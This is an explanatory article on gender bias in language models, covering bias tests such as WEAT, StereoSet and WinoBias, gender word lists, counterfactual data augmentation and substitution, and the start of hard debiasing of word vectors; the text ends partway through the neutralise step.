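# Gender bias mitigation in language models: data augmentation, representation debiasing, output constraints, and the word lists they depend on

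## Gender bias in language models, and the word lists used to find it

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model handles words, sentences or people depending on gender. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from very large amounts of text. Along with grammar and facts, it learns associations, such as *nurse* with *she* and *engineer* with *he*. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and, following the researcher Kate Crawford, distinguished two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for instance when it repeats a stereotype. Allocational harm comes from how a system distributes opportunities, for instance when software that screens job applications ranks women lower.

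Most attempts to measure or reduce gender bias rely on a list of words that people compiled to represent gender, such as *he*, *she*, *king* and *queen*.

### How a model comes to link nurse with she

A model of this kind learns about a word from the words that appear near it. The table below uses invented counts to show how often each word on the left occurs near each word along the top in a small collection of text.

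| | hospital | children | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| he | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| nurse | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| mechanic | 10 | 0 | 50 |

Each row is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a vector, an arrow in space. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which for counts like these runs from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same neighbours in the same proportions). *Nurse* has a cosine of 0.84 with *she* and 0.49 with *he*, while *mechanic* has 0.31 with *she* and 0.94 with *he*. The table doesn't count how often *nurse* occurs next to *she*, so their similarity comes entirely from their counts for *hospital* and *children*.

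Direct counts of word pairs mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave the expected gender unstated. Pair counts alone would therefore suggest that nursing is a male occupation, whereas vectors that draw on all of a word's neighbours place *nurse* closer to *female* than to *male*.

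A word embedding is a compact version of such a row: a vector, or fixed list of usually a few hundred numbers, that represents a word. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Differences between these vectors carry meaning. Subtracting *woman* from *man* gives roughly the same vector as subtracting *queen* from *king*, or *homemaker* from *computer programmer*. The last example gave the Bolukbasi paper its title.

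An embedding gives each word one vector, or list of numbers, so *grandfather* has the same vector whether it means a relative or is a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Newer models instead compute a contextual representation, a vector for the word that depends on the sentence it appears in.

A language model produces probabilities. Models such as GPT-2 and its successors assign one to every possible next word, while masked models such as BERT assign one to each word that could fill a blank, based on the words on both sides. If "the nurse said that" continued with *she* in eight of every ten training examples, a model that fits its data well will give *she* a probability of about 0.8. The training procedure does not distinguish this pattern from the rules of grammar.

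### Direct and indirect, intrinsic and extrinsic

Bolukbasi and colleagues separated two forms of bias. Direct bias means that a word which ought to be neutral lies closer to words of one gender. That *nurse* lies near *woman* proves nothing by itself, since both words refer to people; the sign of bias is that the distances to *woman* and *man* differ. To put a number on this they needed a gender direction, the direction in the vector space along which masculine and feminine words differ most. They took ten pairs such as *she* and *he*, subtracted one vector from the other in each, and found that one common direction, *g*, accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. For a set *N* of neutral words, the direct bias is then

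$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(\vec{w}, g)|^c$$

where *c* sets how strictly the measure treats small leanings. The bars around the cosine stop masculine and feminine leanings from cancelling out. With *c* at 1, the names of 327 occupations scored 0.08, where 0 would mean no leaning at all.

Indirect bias means that neutral words group together because they share gender associations. *Receptionist* lies much closer to *softball* than to *football*, though none of the three words names a gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vectors for *receptionist* and *softball*, rescaled them, and found that 67% of the similarity disappeared. For *pitcher* and *softball*, which are related in meaning, almost none did. The estimate is rough, because words that share a gender association can also be related in meaning, as with *mathematician* and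 *geometry*, which both lean masculine. Indirect bias is a problem for every method in this field because it could remain even after someone deleted all the gendered words from the vocabulary.

Measures can also be intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic measure is based on the model's vectors or word probabilities. An extrinsic measure compares the model's performance across genders on a task, such as sorting biographies by profession. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, favour intrinsic measures because a task brings its own training data, which makes it hard to tell the original model's bias from bias in the new examples. But people use models for tasks, and an intrinsic score does not necessarily predict how a model will behave on them.

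Bias amplification means that a model's predictions are more skewed than the data it learned from. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which 80% of the secretaries in the training data are women, but the model predicts that 90% of the secretaries in new cases are women.

### The main tests

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a tool from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words under time pressure, and faster sorting suggests that two ideas sit together in the mind. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine. WEAT takes four lists. In one gender version, *X* holds eight mathematics words (*algebra*, *geometry*), *Y* eight arts words (*poetry*, *dance*),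 *A* eight masculine words (*man*, *brother*, *he*) and *B* eight feminine ones (*woman*, *sister*, *she*). The association of a single word *w* is its average cosine with the masculine list minus its average cosine with the feminine list:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The effect size compares the two sets of target words and divides by the spread:

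$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

A value of 0 means no difference and the maximum is 2. To check whether chance could produce the result, the tester re-divides the words of *X* and *Y* into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger. The test gave 1.06 for mathematics against arts, and 1.81 for men's and women's first names against career and family words. The experiment on 38,797 people that matches the second test had given 0.72, but this figure is not comparable with 1.81 because the "subjects" of WEAT are words. Later work usually cites the published version of the paper, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, for the test.

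StereoSet drops the vectors and works with probabilities. Crowd workers in the United States wrote sentences with a blank and three ways to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" the options are *soft* (the stereotype), *determined* (its opposite) and *fish* (nonsense). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype likelier than its opposite, and the ideal is 50. The nonsense option guards against a cheap way to win, because a model that understood nothing would also score 50. Nadeem and colleagues therefore combine the stereotype score *ss* with a language modelling score *lms*, the percentage of items on which the model ranks a meaningful option above the meaningless one:

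$$\text{icat} = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\,100 - ss)}{50}$$

A perfect model scores 100, a model that guesses at random scores 50, and one that always picks the stereotype scores 0. Of the 16,995 items, 2,022 concern gender.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, the first sentence describes an important discovery as something "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second replaces *female* with *male*. Some names and words are more common than others, so comparing the raw probabilities of two sentences would partly measure word frequency. To avoid this, the scoring method leaves the differing words visible, hides the shared words one at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives those shared words. The result is again the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped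 sentence scores higher, with 50 as the ideal. On the 262 gender pairs, BERT scored 58.0, RoBERTa 57.3 and ALBERT 64.9.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use them. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) treats StereoSet as foundational but notes that it does not show where in a model the bias is. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes how CrowS-Pairs, built for masked models, also works with models that predict the next word. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025), which used both datasets, warns that a model that does well on them may still be biased.

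The remaining two tests are extrinsic. WinoBias, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2018, tests coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", *she* must be the physician, but a system that relies on stereotypes will pick the secretary. The dataset has 3,160 sentences, and the bias measure is the gap in performance between those that fit the stereotype and those that go against it. Bias in Bios, by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), is closer to ordinary text. According to Stańczak and Augenstein, it contains 397,340 online biographies labelled with the subject's occupation and gender. A classifier predicts the occupation, and the tester checks whether it recognises, for example, female surgeons as reliably as male ones.

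### What a gender lexicon is for

A gender lexicon is a list of words compiled to represent gender. Some lexicons score each word, such as one that Ramakrishna and colleagues drew from film scripts, which rates 10,000 words from −1 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine) and puts *bride* at 0.84. The lists that matter most for mitigation are cruder. They include or exclude words without scoring them, and they have at least five different uses.

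| Role of the list | What a method does with it | Sample entries |
|---|---|---|
| Swap pairs | Exchanges each word for its partner in a text | *son*–*daughter*, *mother*–*father* |
| Pairs that define a gender direction | Subtracts one vector from the other and combines the differences | *she*–*he*, *woman*–*man*, *herself*–*himself* |
| Gendered words to leave alone | Exempts them from correction | *queen*, *businesswoman*, *sperm* |
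| Target words to neutralise | Tests them for a gender leaning, or removes it | *nurse*, *receptionist*, *programmer* |
| First names | Uses them as signs of a person's gender, or masks them | *Amy*, *Lisa*; *John*, *Paul* |

Distinguishing the roles matters because a mistake has a different effect in each. If the swap pairs include *she*–*he* but omit *waitress*–*waiter*, "she is a waitress" becomes "he is a waitress". If the list of words to leave alone omits *stepmother*, a method may remove that word's gender, because Bolukbasi and colleagues treat every word not on the list as neutral.

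Bolukbasi and colleagues relied heavily on judgement to build their list of gender-specific words. From 26,377 frequent words, they took those whose dictionary definition contained a word such as *female*, *man* or *wife*, then reviewed the candidates by hand and treated doubtful cases as neutral. The resulting 218 words include *deer*, *lion*, *ballerina* and *feminism*, but not *vest* or other clothing words. They then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 entries for the full vocabulary. They call the choice of words subjective and recommend adapting it to the application. Researchers disagree about how much such choices affect results.

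First names are the least clear-cut words in these lists. When Bolukbasi and colleagues checked their ten pairs against words that crowd workers considered gendered by definition, *she*–*he* sorted 92% of them correctly and *Mary*–*John* only 75%, the lowest of the ten. A name's gender can also vary between countries. Stańczak and Augenstein give the example of *Andrea*, a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English or German. Yet names carry a good deal of information about gender. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took 50 androgynous names, such as *Kelly* and *Jamie*, and found that the gender leaning of their vectors correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with those names.

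Some words are also used both to remove bias and to measure it. Six of the ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to find the gender direction consist entirely of words on the gender lists in the mathematics version of WEAT. A method that removes this direction and then does well on that test has been evaluated partly on the same words used to find the direction.

### Three places to intervene

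In a 2019 survey, Sun and colleagues divided the methods into those that work on text and its representations and those that adjust the prediction algorithm. They also noted that some methods require retraining the model, while others modify a trained one. In 2021, Stańczak and Augenstein catalogued more methods and divided them into data manipulation and algorithm adjustment, placing the treatment of vectors under algorithms. Sorting the methods by where they act avoids this inconsistency and gives three families. The first rewrites the training text, usually by swapping gendered words. The second changes the representation by removing gender from the vectors a model uses internally. The third constrains the output with a rule that limits gender imbalance in the model's predictions.

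### Whether to remove the associations at all

Many of the associations are accurate. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the gender leaning of 50 occupation words with the share of women in those occupations in 2015 US labour statistics and found a correlation of 0.90. They argue that this is a reason to leave the vectors alone. For example, debiasing would make an embedding less useful to someone studying old job advertisements to find out whether men or women held certain posts. They add that societies disagree about which associations are prejudices, and change their views over time, so no algorithm can contain a permanent definition. In their view, debiasing changes how a system represents the world, although the problem is how it acts, and prejudice can return through proxies anyway. They sum up their position as "Awareness is better than blindness". People also have biased associations,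 but can still follow a rule against acting on them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that a biased embedding may capture useful statistics in special cases, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality. To show how bias can affect a system's decisions, they describe a search engine that uses an embedding to rank the web pages of computer science doctoral students. If two pages are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary, the search engine ranks John's higher because the embedding places computing terms closer to men's names. They argue that software should at least not make matters worse, even if embeddings merely reflect society and society is what needs fixing.

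In the hypothetical search example, it may be true that most programmers are men, but this doesn't help rank two people whose pages already establish that they study computer science. Their pages are better evidence about them than a statistic about the group. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues raise a harder case, machine translation. Turkish has a single pronoun for *he* and *she*, and Google Translate at the time rendered one pair of sentences as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The original gives no evidence of gender, so a guess from the statistics is the most likely to be right. But a system that always prints the most likely pronoun turns a 60% majority into 100% of its output, which amplifies the imbalance even when the underlying figure is correct.

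So the accuracy of an association does not settle whether a system may act on it, and the two sides disagree about this less than their slogans suggest. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues want remedies tailored to each application, while Bolukbasi and colleagues want neutral vectors by default, with exceptions. The objection to blindness is strongest against editing a general-purpose representation that thousands of unknown applications will share. It is much weaker against a rule on the output of one system, where someone can say what a fair result would be. The sceptics also support some intervention before training, since one of their suggestions was to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible.

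## Rewriting the training text by swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) aims to reduce the gender bias a model learns from its training text by balancing that text. It adds a copy of the text with every gendered word swapped for its counterpart, so that each sentence about a woman has a matching sentence about a man. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method under that name in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*.

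CDA is attractive because editing the training text requires no theory of how a model's vectors store gender. Removing gender from the vectors themselves does require one, for instance that gender lies along a single direction. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) give this as their reason for preferring CDA to methods that edit vectors.

### Does the bias come from the data?

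There is good evidence that much of a model's gender bias comes from its training text. Lu and colleagues tracked their models through training and found that bias grew as the error shrank, so the models became more biased by getting better at predicting their text.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether stereotypical pronouns in training text contribute to a model's gender bias. They took saved intermediate states of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and repeated a short stretch of its training. In documents that mentioned a profession the model stereotyped, they changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. They left the rest of the text and the order of the documents unchanged. The gap on WinoBias, a gender bias benchmark, shrank at both model sizes for typically male and typically female professions, but it did not disappear.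 The researchers don't claim that pronouns are the only cause.

Balanced text may be a good start for a model without guaranteeing balanced behaviour after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 to write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open, and compared the base model with versions from each stage of post-training. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage and 3.1 times after the last. Yet the text used in the first stage contains only 7.7% more feminine than masculine words, and most of the 15 occupations studied appear in it mainly with men, so counting words in that text would not have predicted the change.

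### The swap, step by step

Let *D* be a set of training examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, and let *c* be the intervention, a rule that rewrites the input. The augmented dataset is

$$D_{\text{CDA}} = D \cup \{(c(x),\,y) : (x,y) \in D\}$$

The answer *y* stays the same in the copy. In coreference resolution, for example, *y* records which phrases refer to the same person. If *the doctor* and *he* refer to the same person in the original, *the doctor* and *she* do in the copy. The model trains on each problem twice, with the genders reversed but the same answer, so gender stops being a useful clue. A language model has no separate answer to preserve because it is trained to predict the text itself.

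The simplest intervention is the naive swap, which exchanges every word on a list of swap pairs for its partner. The list that Lu and colleagues compiled has 124 pairs. Suppose the original text has 100 sentences about nurses, 80 with *she* and 20 with *he*:

| | *nurse* with *she* | *nurse* with *he* | Share with *she* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Swapped copy | 20 | 80 | 20% |
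| Both together | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A model that fits the combined text well will give the two pronouns equal probability. The word *nurse* never changes and doesn't need to be on any list. The swap balances every word that occurs near a listed gendered word, including words whose associations nobody thought to check. This is an advantage over methods that need a list of the words to correct.

The naive swap makes grammatical errors with English pronouns. *Her* corresponds to both *him* and *his*, so the swap turns "her teacher was proud of her" into either "him teacher was proud of him" or "his teacher was proud of his". The grammatical version of CDA uses part-of-speech tags, which label each word with its grammatical role, to change the possessive *her* to *his* and the object *her* to *him*, producing "his teacher was proud of him". *His* also has two counterparts, because "his book"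 should become "her book" while "the book was his" should become "the book was hers". Nadkarni and colleagues distinguished these two uses with a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence.

Proper names make swapping harder. Changing *Queen Elizabeth* to *King Elizabeth* produces nonsense, so Lu and colleagues leave a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper name. If a passage mentions Elizabeth and then calls her *she* and *the queen*, neither term is swapped. This requires coreference labels, which mark the words that refer to the same person. Their coreference dataset already contained these labels, but labeling ordinary text requires running a coreference system, and such systems have gender biases themselves.

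The exception also weakens the method. Suppose that 30 of the 80 *she* sentences above give the nurse's name, as do 10 of the 20 *he* sentences. Those 40 sentences enter the copy unchanged, so the combined text has 120 sentences with *she* and 80 with *he*. The share with *she* falls from 80% to 60%, whereas swapping every sentence would bring it down to 50%.

### What CDA did in the first experiments

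Lu and colleagues measured bias in coreference systems by writing 20 template sentences, such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late", and filling them with about 60 occupations. A coreference system scores how likely each pair of phrases is to refer to the same person. An occupation's bias is the average difference between its scores with *he* and with *she*, and the overall bias is the average size of these differences across occupations. Lu and colleagues compared CDA with embedding debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues' method of removing the gender direction from word vectors. Accuracy is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds.

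| Treatment | Bias | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 67.2 |
| Embedding debiasing | 2.03 | 67.1 |
| CDA (grammatical) | 1.03 | 67.4 |
| Both | 0.51 | 67.1 |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) removed about two thirds of the measured bias, twice as much as embedding debiasing did, with no loss of accuracy. The two methods also worked well together.

That system kept its word vectors fixed during training. Results from a second system, which continued to adjust its vectors, are stronger evidence for changing the training text. Debiasing the vectors before training reduced bias only from 2.95 to 2.50, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the system had relearned much of the bias from that text. Debiasing after training reduced bias to 0.90 but lowered accuracy by three points. CDA alone reduced bias to 0.93 with almost no loss of accuracy. Combining CDA with debiasing after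 training gave a higher bias score than either method alone, 2.03, and the bias now favoured women.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles. The grammatical version cut the bias score by 46% and the naive version by 85%, and both barely changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text. The naive version swaps more words, including some that the grammatical version leaves unchanged to avoid mismatches with names. The test also favours the naive version, because the test sentences differ only in words such as *he* and *she*, which the naive swap had balanced in training. Lu and colleagues therefore expect it to remove nearly all the bias that such a test can detect. They suspect that its small effect on perplexity was luck, since only about 7,600 of the 36,700 sentences contained a gendered word.

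### Hiding names before the swap

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) independently developed much the same technique in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, the paper that introduced WinoBias, but dealt with names differently. They worked with OntoNotes, the standard training text for coreference systems, and found that over 80% of the people or things referred to by a gendered pronoun were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

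Their procedure first uses a program to replace each name with a code, which stays the same throughout a document. "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to his house", which can then be swapped to "E1 went to her house" without the pronoun conflicting with the name. To build the swap list, they showed phrases from OntoNotes to crowd workers, who marked each as male, female or neither and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. The most common replacement for each word went on the list. Finally, they trained coreference systems on the original and swapped texts together.

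Since they tested the steps in several combinations, it is possible to see what each contributed. These are the scores of their neural system on the harder type of WinoBias sentence, where grammar gives no help, and on OntoNotes:

| Treatment | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Names hidden | 73.5 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| Names hidden, debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 66.5 |
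| Names hidden, swapped copy added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 | 66.3 |

The gap shrank from 26.6 points to 1.1 because the system's accuracy fell 12 points on sentences where the stereotype matched the right answer and rose 13 points on sentences where it didn't. Nearly all the lost accuracy on OntoNotes came from hiding the names rather than from swapping the gendered words.

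In *Stereotype and Skew* (2021), De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues applied the same method to BERT. They distinguished stereotype, the tendency to match pronouns to typical occupations, from skew, a general preference for one gender's pronouns. BERT showed less of both after fine-tuning (further training for a task) on the augmented text than after fine-tuning on the original text. They also tested whether the model fine-tuned on augmented text could still match pronouns to people called Alice and Bob. It scored a few points lower than the original BERT on the easier WinoBias sentences, and they suspect that training on codes had made it less used to names. It scored higher than the original on the harder sentences, so any damage was limited.

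### Substitution instead of duplication

Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to adding a swapped copy to the original text, because a text that contains almost everything twice has unnatural statistics. Nearly all its word counts are even, and almost no word occurs exactly once, whereas many words in natural text do. It also has too few different words for its length. According to Heaps' law, vocabulary grows roughly as a power of text length, with an exponent often near one half, so doubling the amount of natural text should add about 40% to the vocabulary, but a swapped copy adds almost none. Hall Maudslay and colleagues admit that the effect on word vectors is hard to predict, but they would rather not train an algorithm on text so unlike what it was designed for.

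Their alternative is counterfactual data substitution (CDS). The program tosses a coin for each document and, if it comes up heads, replaces the original with the swapped version, so the text stays the same length. The nurse example should then have about 50 sentences with *she* and 50 with *he*. The program swaps whole documents because a document would be incoherent if a person's gender changed halfway through. The balance depends on chance, however. If the 100 nurse sentences are in 100 different documents, the number with *she* will usually be within ten of 50, but if one long document contains 40 of them, a single toss decides all 40. In large collections this should matter little except for rare words.

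### Pairing names

Their second proposal, the Names Intervention, deals with the exception for proper names. In their example, a text introduces Tom and then says "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because *he* refers to Tom, the grammatical version of CDA duplicates the sentence unchanged. They argue that this can strengthen the link between *he* and *executive*. The relative effect is less clear because much of the surrounding text is duplicated too, but at best this version of CDA leaves the association untreated.

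The Names Intervention swaps the names as well. It needs a fixed partner for each name, and choosing the partners takes some care. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used records from the US Social Security Administration, which show how many boys and how many girls received each name. Two things have to match:

- **Gender-specificity.** If *Taylor*, which both boys and girls have, were paired with *John*, a male Taylor would become John and his gender would not change.
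- **Frequency.** If *James* were paired with the much rarer *Sybil*, nearly all the Sybils in the new text would be former Jameses. *Sybil* would take over the masculine associations of *James*.

They therefore plotted each name by two counts, one for the gender that has it more often and one for the other, so that names close together are similar in both. They then used the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for matching the members of two groups, to pair the 2,500 most common names of each gender with the smallest total distance between paired names. A named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names in text, distinguishes the names *Rose* and *Mark* from the flower and the verb.

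If the method also swaps names, it can change pronouns to match and no longer needs a coreference system. In tests on word vectors, only the versions that swapped names clearly reduced indirect bias. Swapping names also introduces factual errors, since a sentence about a real Elizabeth becomes a false one about a man. This hardly matters for word vectors, but it would matter for a language model that people expect to be accurate about real people.

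### Swapping during pretraining

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from general text. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried CDA at this stage on BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT, using swapped sentences from Wikipedia. One-sided CDA further trains a finished model on the swapped sentences alone. Two-sided CDA trains a new model from scratch on both the original and swapped sentences.

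The one-sided version changed the bias measures more but sometimes overshot, so that the model came to favor pairings against the stereotype. This can happen in the nurse example, where a model that first learned from 80 sentences with *she* and 20 with *he* is then trained only on the reverse, and nothing in the new text stops the shift at the midpoint. *Pythia* (Biderman and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of a pretraining run. Stereotyping on WinoBias fell at all four model sizes tested, and the largest model went past neutral.

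Two-sided CDA gave steadier results. Webster and colleagues found that, in the large version of BERT, it reduced the correlation between how strongly the model linked *she* to an occupation and the real share of women in that occupation from 0.37 to 0.25. In a test of whether the model rates "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking" as more similar to "a nurse is walking", the equivalent correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.06, though it varied a good deal between runs. Accuracy hardly changed. But two-sided CDA brought no improvement on Bias in Bios, the one test built from real biographies.

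Webster and colleagues noticed that the tests on which CDA helped most all used the same list of gendered terms. Another of their tests counts how many of the model's completions of sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" depend significantly on gender. CDA reduced the average count from 1.0 to 0.1 when the sentence began with a listed noun such as *the poetess*, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when it began with a first name, which the swap had not covered.

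They then swapped only names beginning with A to M. When the gender of each replacement name was random, the count also fell for names from N to Z, from 2.5 to 2.0. Always choosing a name of the opposite gender helped much less. Swapping can evidently affect names outside its list, though the effect was much larger for the swapped names, where the count fell from 3.9 to 1.2.

### What the extra text costs

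Doubling the text is a minor inconvenience for a small coreference dataset, but it adds a lot of computation to pretraining. Webster and colleagues needed 36 hours on a large array of Google's AI chips to pretrain one BERT model with two-sided CDA. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, estimate that a single BERT pretraining run takes more than 500 GPU-hours on current hardware, and BERT is tiny by today's standards. They see this as one reason most research uses models that others have already trained. They instead experimented on a BERT-like model trained on about 100 million words, which took roughly 30 GPU-hours per run.

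They added swapped versions of only the sentences that contained a gendered term, which made the text 59% longer. The model was slower to learn some aspects of language at first, but with longer training it nearly matched the performance of an untreated model, and its bias stopped growing. As a control, they duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences without swapping anything. Performance dropped by the same amount, but bias hardly fell. In this experiment, the swapping reduced bias and the repetition lowered performance, which supports substitution.

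Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, explain differently why CDA often harms language modelling. They blame the swapped sentences, which drift away from natural text, and have a larger model rewrite them. Both explanations may be right, since Parihar and colleagues fine-tune already trained models on a small swapped text, where odd sentences make up a much larger share of the training data.

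Another way to save is to keep only the copies that matter. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, worked with classifiers that detect sexist or toxic comments. Their gender equity score measures how much the classifier's output *f* changes when the genders in a sentence *s* are swapped to give *s′*:

$$\text{GE}(s) = \lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert_2$$

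A comment with no gendered words scores 0 because its swapped copy is identical to the original. A high score means the classifier is relying on gender, so the swapped copy, with the original label, is useful for training. The scores are computed after one pass through the data, and the classifier is then trained on the highest-scoring copies and a random portion of the original comments.

This method used at most half as many examples as CDA and produced fairer classifiers than either CDA or CDS on all three datasets tested. Accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell by no more than 3%, but the researchers had made that limit a condition for choosing settings, so the result shows only that such settings exist. The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the method still requires generating every copy and partly training the classifier several times to score the copies.

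Researchers who start from a trained model can further reduce the computation or data they need. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) reports that training a small set of added parameters on CDA text, with the rest of the model frozen, can reduce gender bias as much as full fine-tuning while using less time and memory. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023), Thakur, Jain and colleagues used as few as 10 examples, chosen because BERT's predictions on them were the most biased. They replaced gendered words with neutral ones or with phrases such as "he or she". The gains were modest. With 100 examples, the phrases lowered BERT's StereoSet stereotype score from 60.3 to 58.0, where 50 is ideal, but its language modelling score fell from 84.2 to 78.7.

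### What each version needs

All these methods need a list, and most need other tools as well.

| Version | Lists | Other resources | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive CDA (Lu and colleagues) | 124 swap pairs | None | A full copy |
| Grammatical CDA (Lu and colleagues) | The same pairs | Part-of-speech tags, coreference labels | A full copy |
| CDA with hidden names (Zhao and colleagues) | Swap rules from crowd workers | Name finder, part-of-speech tags | A full copy |
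| CDS with the Names Intervention (Hall Maudslay and colleagues) | Swap pairs, 2,500 pairs of names | Birth records, name finder | None |
| Pronoun swap in selected documents (Nadkarni and colleagues) | Pronouns, professions | Parser, saved states of the model | None |
| CDA with selected copies (Zayed and colleagues) | Gendered words, names | Labelled examples, partly trained classifiers | Up to half the original |

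The tools are easy to obtain for English, but the word lists are weaker because researchers reuse them. Thakur and colleagues took gendered words from the list of Lu and colleagues, and *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) uses a list that matches it almost pair for pair. Both Lu and colleagues' list and the 2024 list pair *manager* with *manageress*, so the swap turns "she is a manager" into "he is a manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this preserves a masculine meaning that *manager* has largely lost. Lu and colleagues' list also pairs *governor* with *matron*.

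Some strongly gendered words, such as *breastfeed* and *uterus*, have no counterpart to swap in. Swapping also fails when a sentence makes sense for only one gender, as in Thakur and colleagues' example "She needs to see a gynecologist". Word pairs leave out people who are neither men nor women. In languages where adjectives or verbs agree with a noun's gender, swapping only the noun makes the sentence ungrammatical.

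## Removing a gender direction from word vectors

Hard debiasing edits word vectors after training, whereas swapping gendered words balances the text before a model learns from it. The method assumes that gender occupies a small, identifiable part of the vector space. If so, a program can find that part, remove it from the vectors of neutral words such as *nurse*, and keep it for words such as *queen*, whose meaning includes gender.

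Bolukbasi and colleagues developed the method for word embeddings. Current language models use contextual representations instead, so editing a fixed table of word vectors is no longer enough. But later methods for these models build on the same idea and make the same main assumption.

### Finding the direction

A single pair of words gives a poor estimate of the gender direction. For instance, *man* is also a verb and an exclamation, so the difference between *woman* and *man* reflects more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined their ten pairs using principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on.

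Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the vectors of the two words in pair *i*, each scaled to length 1. The method measures each word from the midpoint of its own pair. For ten pairs, the matrix it analyses works out to

$$C = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(x_i - y_i)(x_i - y_i)^{\top}$$

The gender direction *g* is the first principal component of *C*. This is the unit vector along which the ten differences have the largest total squared length.

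The original code uses the midpoints, but the paper describes a principal component analysis of the ten differences. The standard version of that analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is roughly the gender direction itself, so it would remove the direction the method is meant to find. The open-source library Responsibly, which reimplements the method, follows the original code and notes the mismatch as a mistake in the paper.

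How well one direction represents gender depends on the vectors. In the original Google News embedding, the first component accounted for about 60% of the variation among the pairs, while ten random directions would account for roughly 10% each. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained new vectors on news text and Wikipedia, the first component accounted for only about 40%, and they needed two components to pass 70%. The Responsibly library stops with an error if the first component accounts for less than 50%.

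### Neutralise and equalise

The first editing step, neutralise, deletes the gender component from every neutral word *w* and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and the gender direction is (1, 0), so the first number is the gender component. If *babysit* is (0.28, 0.96), setting the first number to zero gives (0, 0.96), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1).

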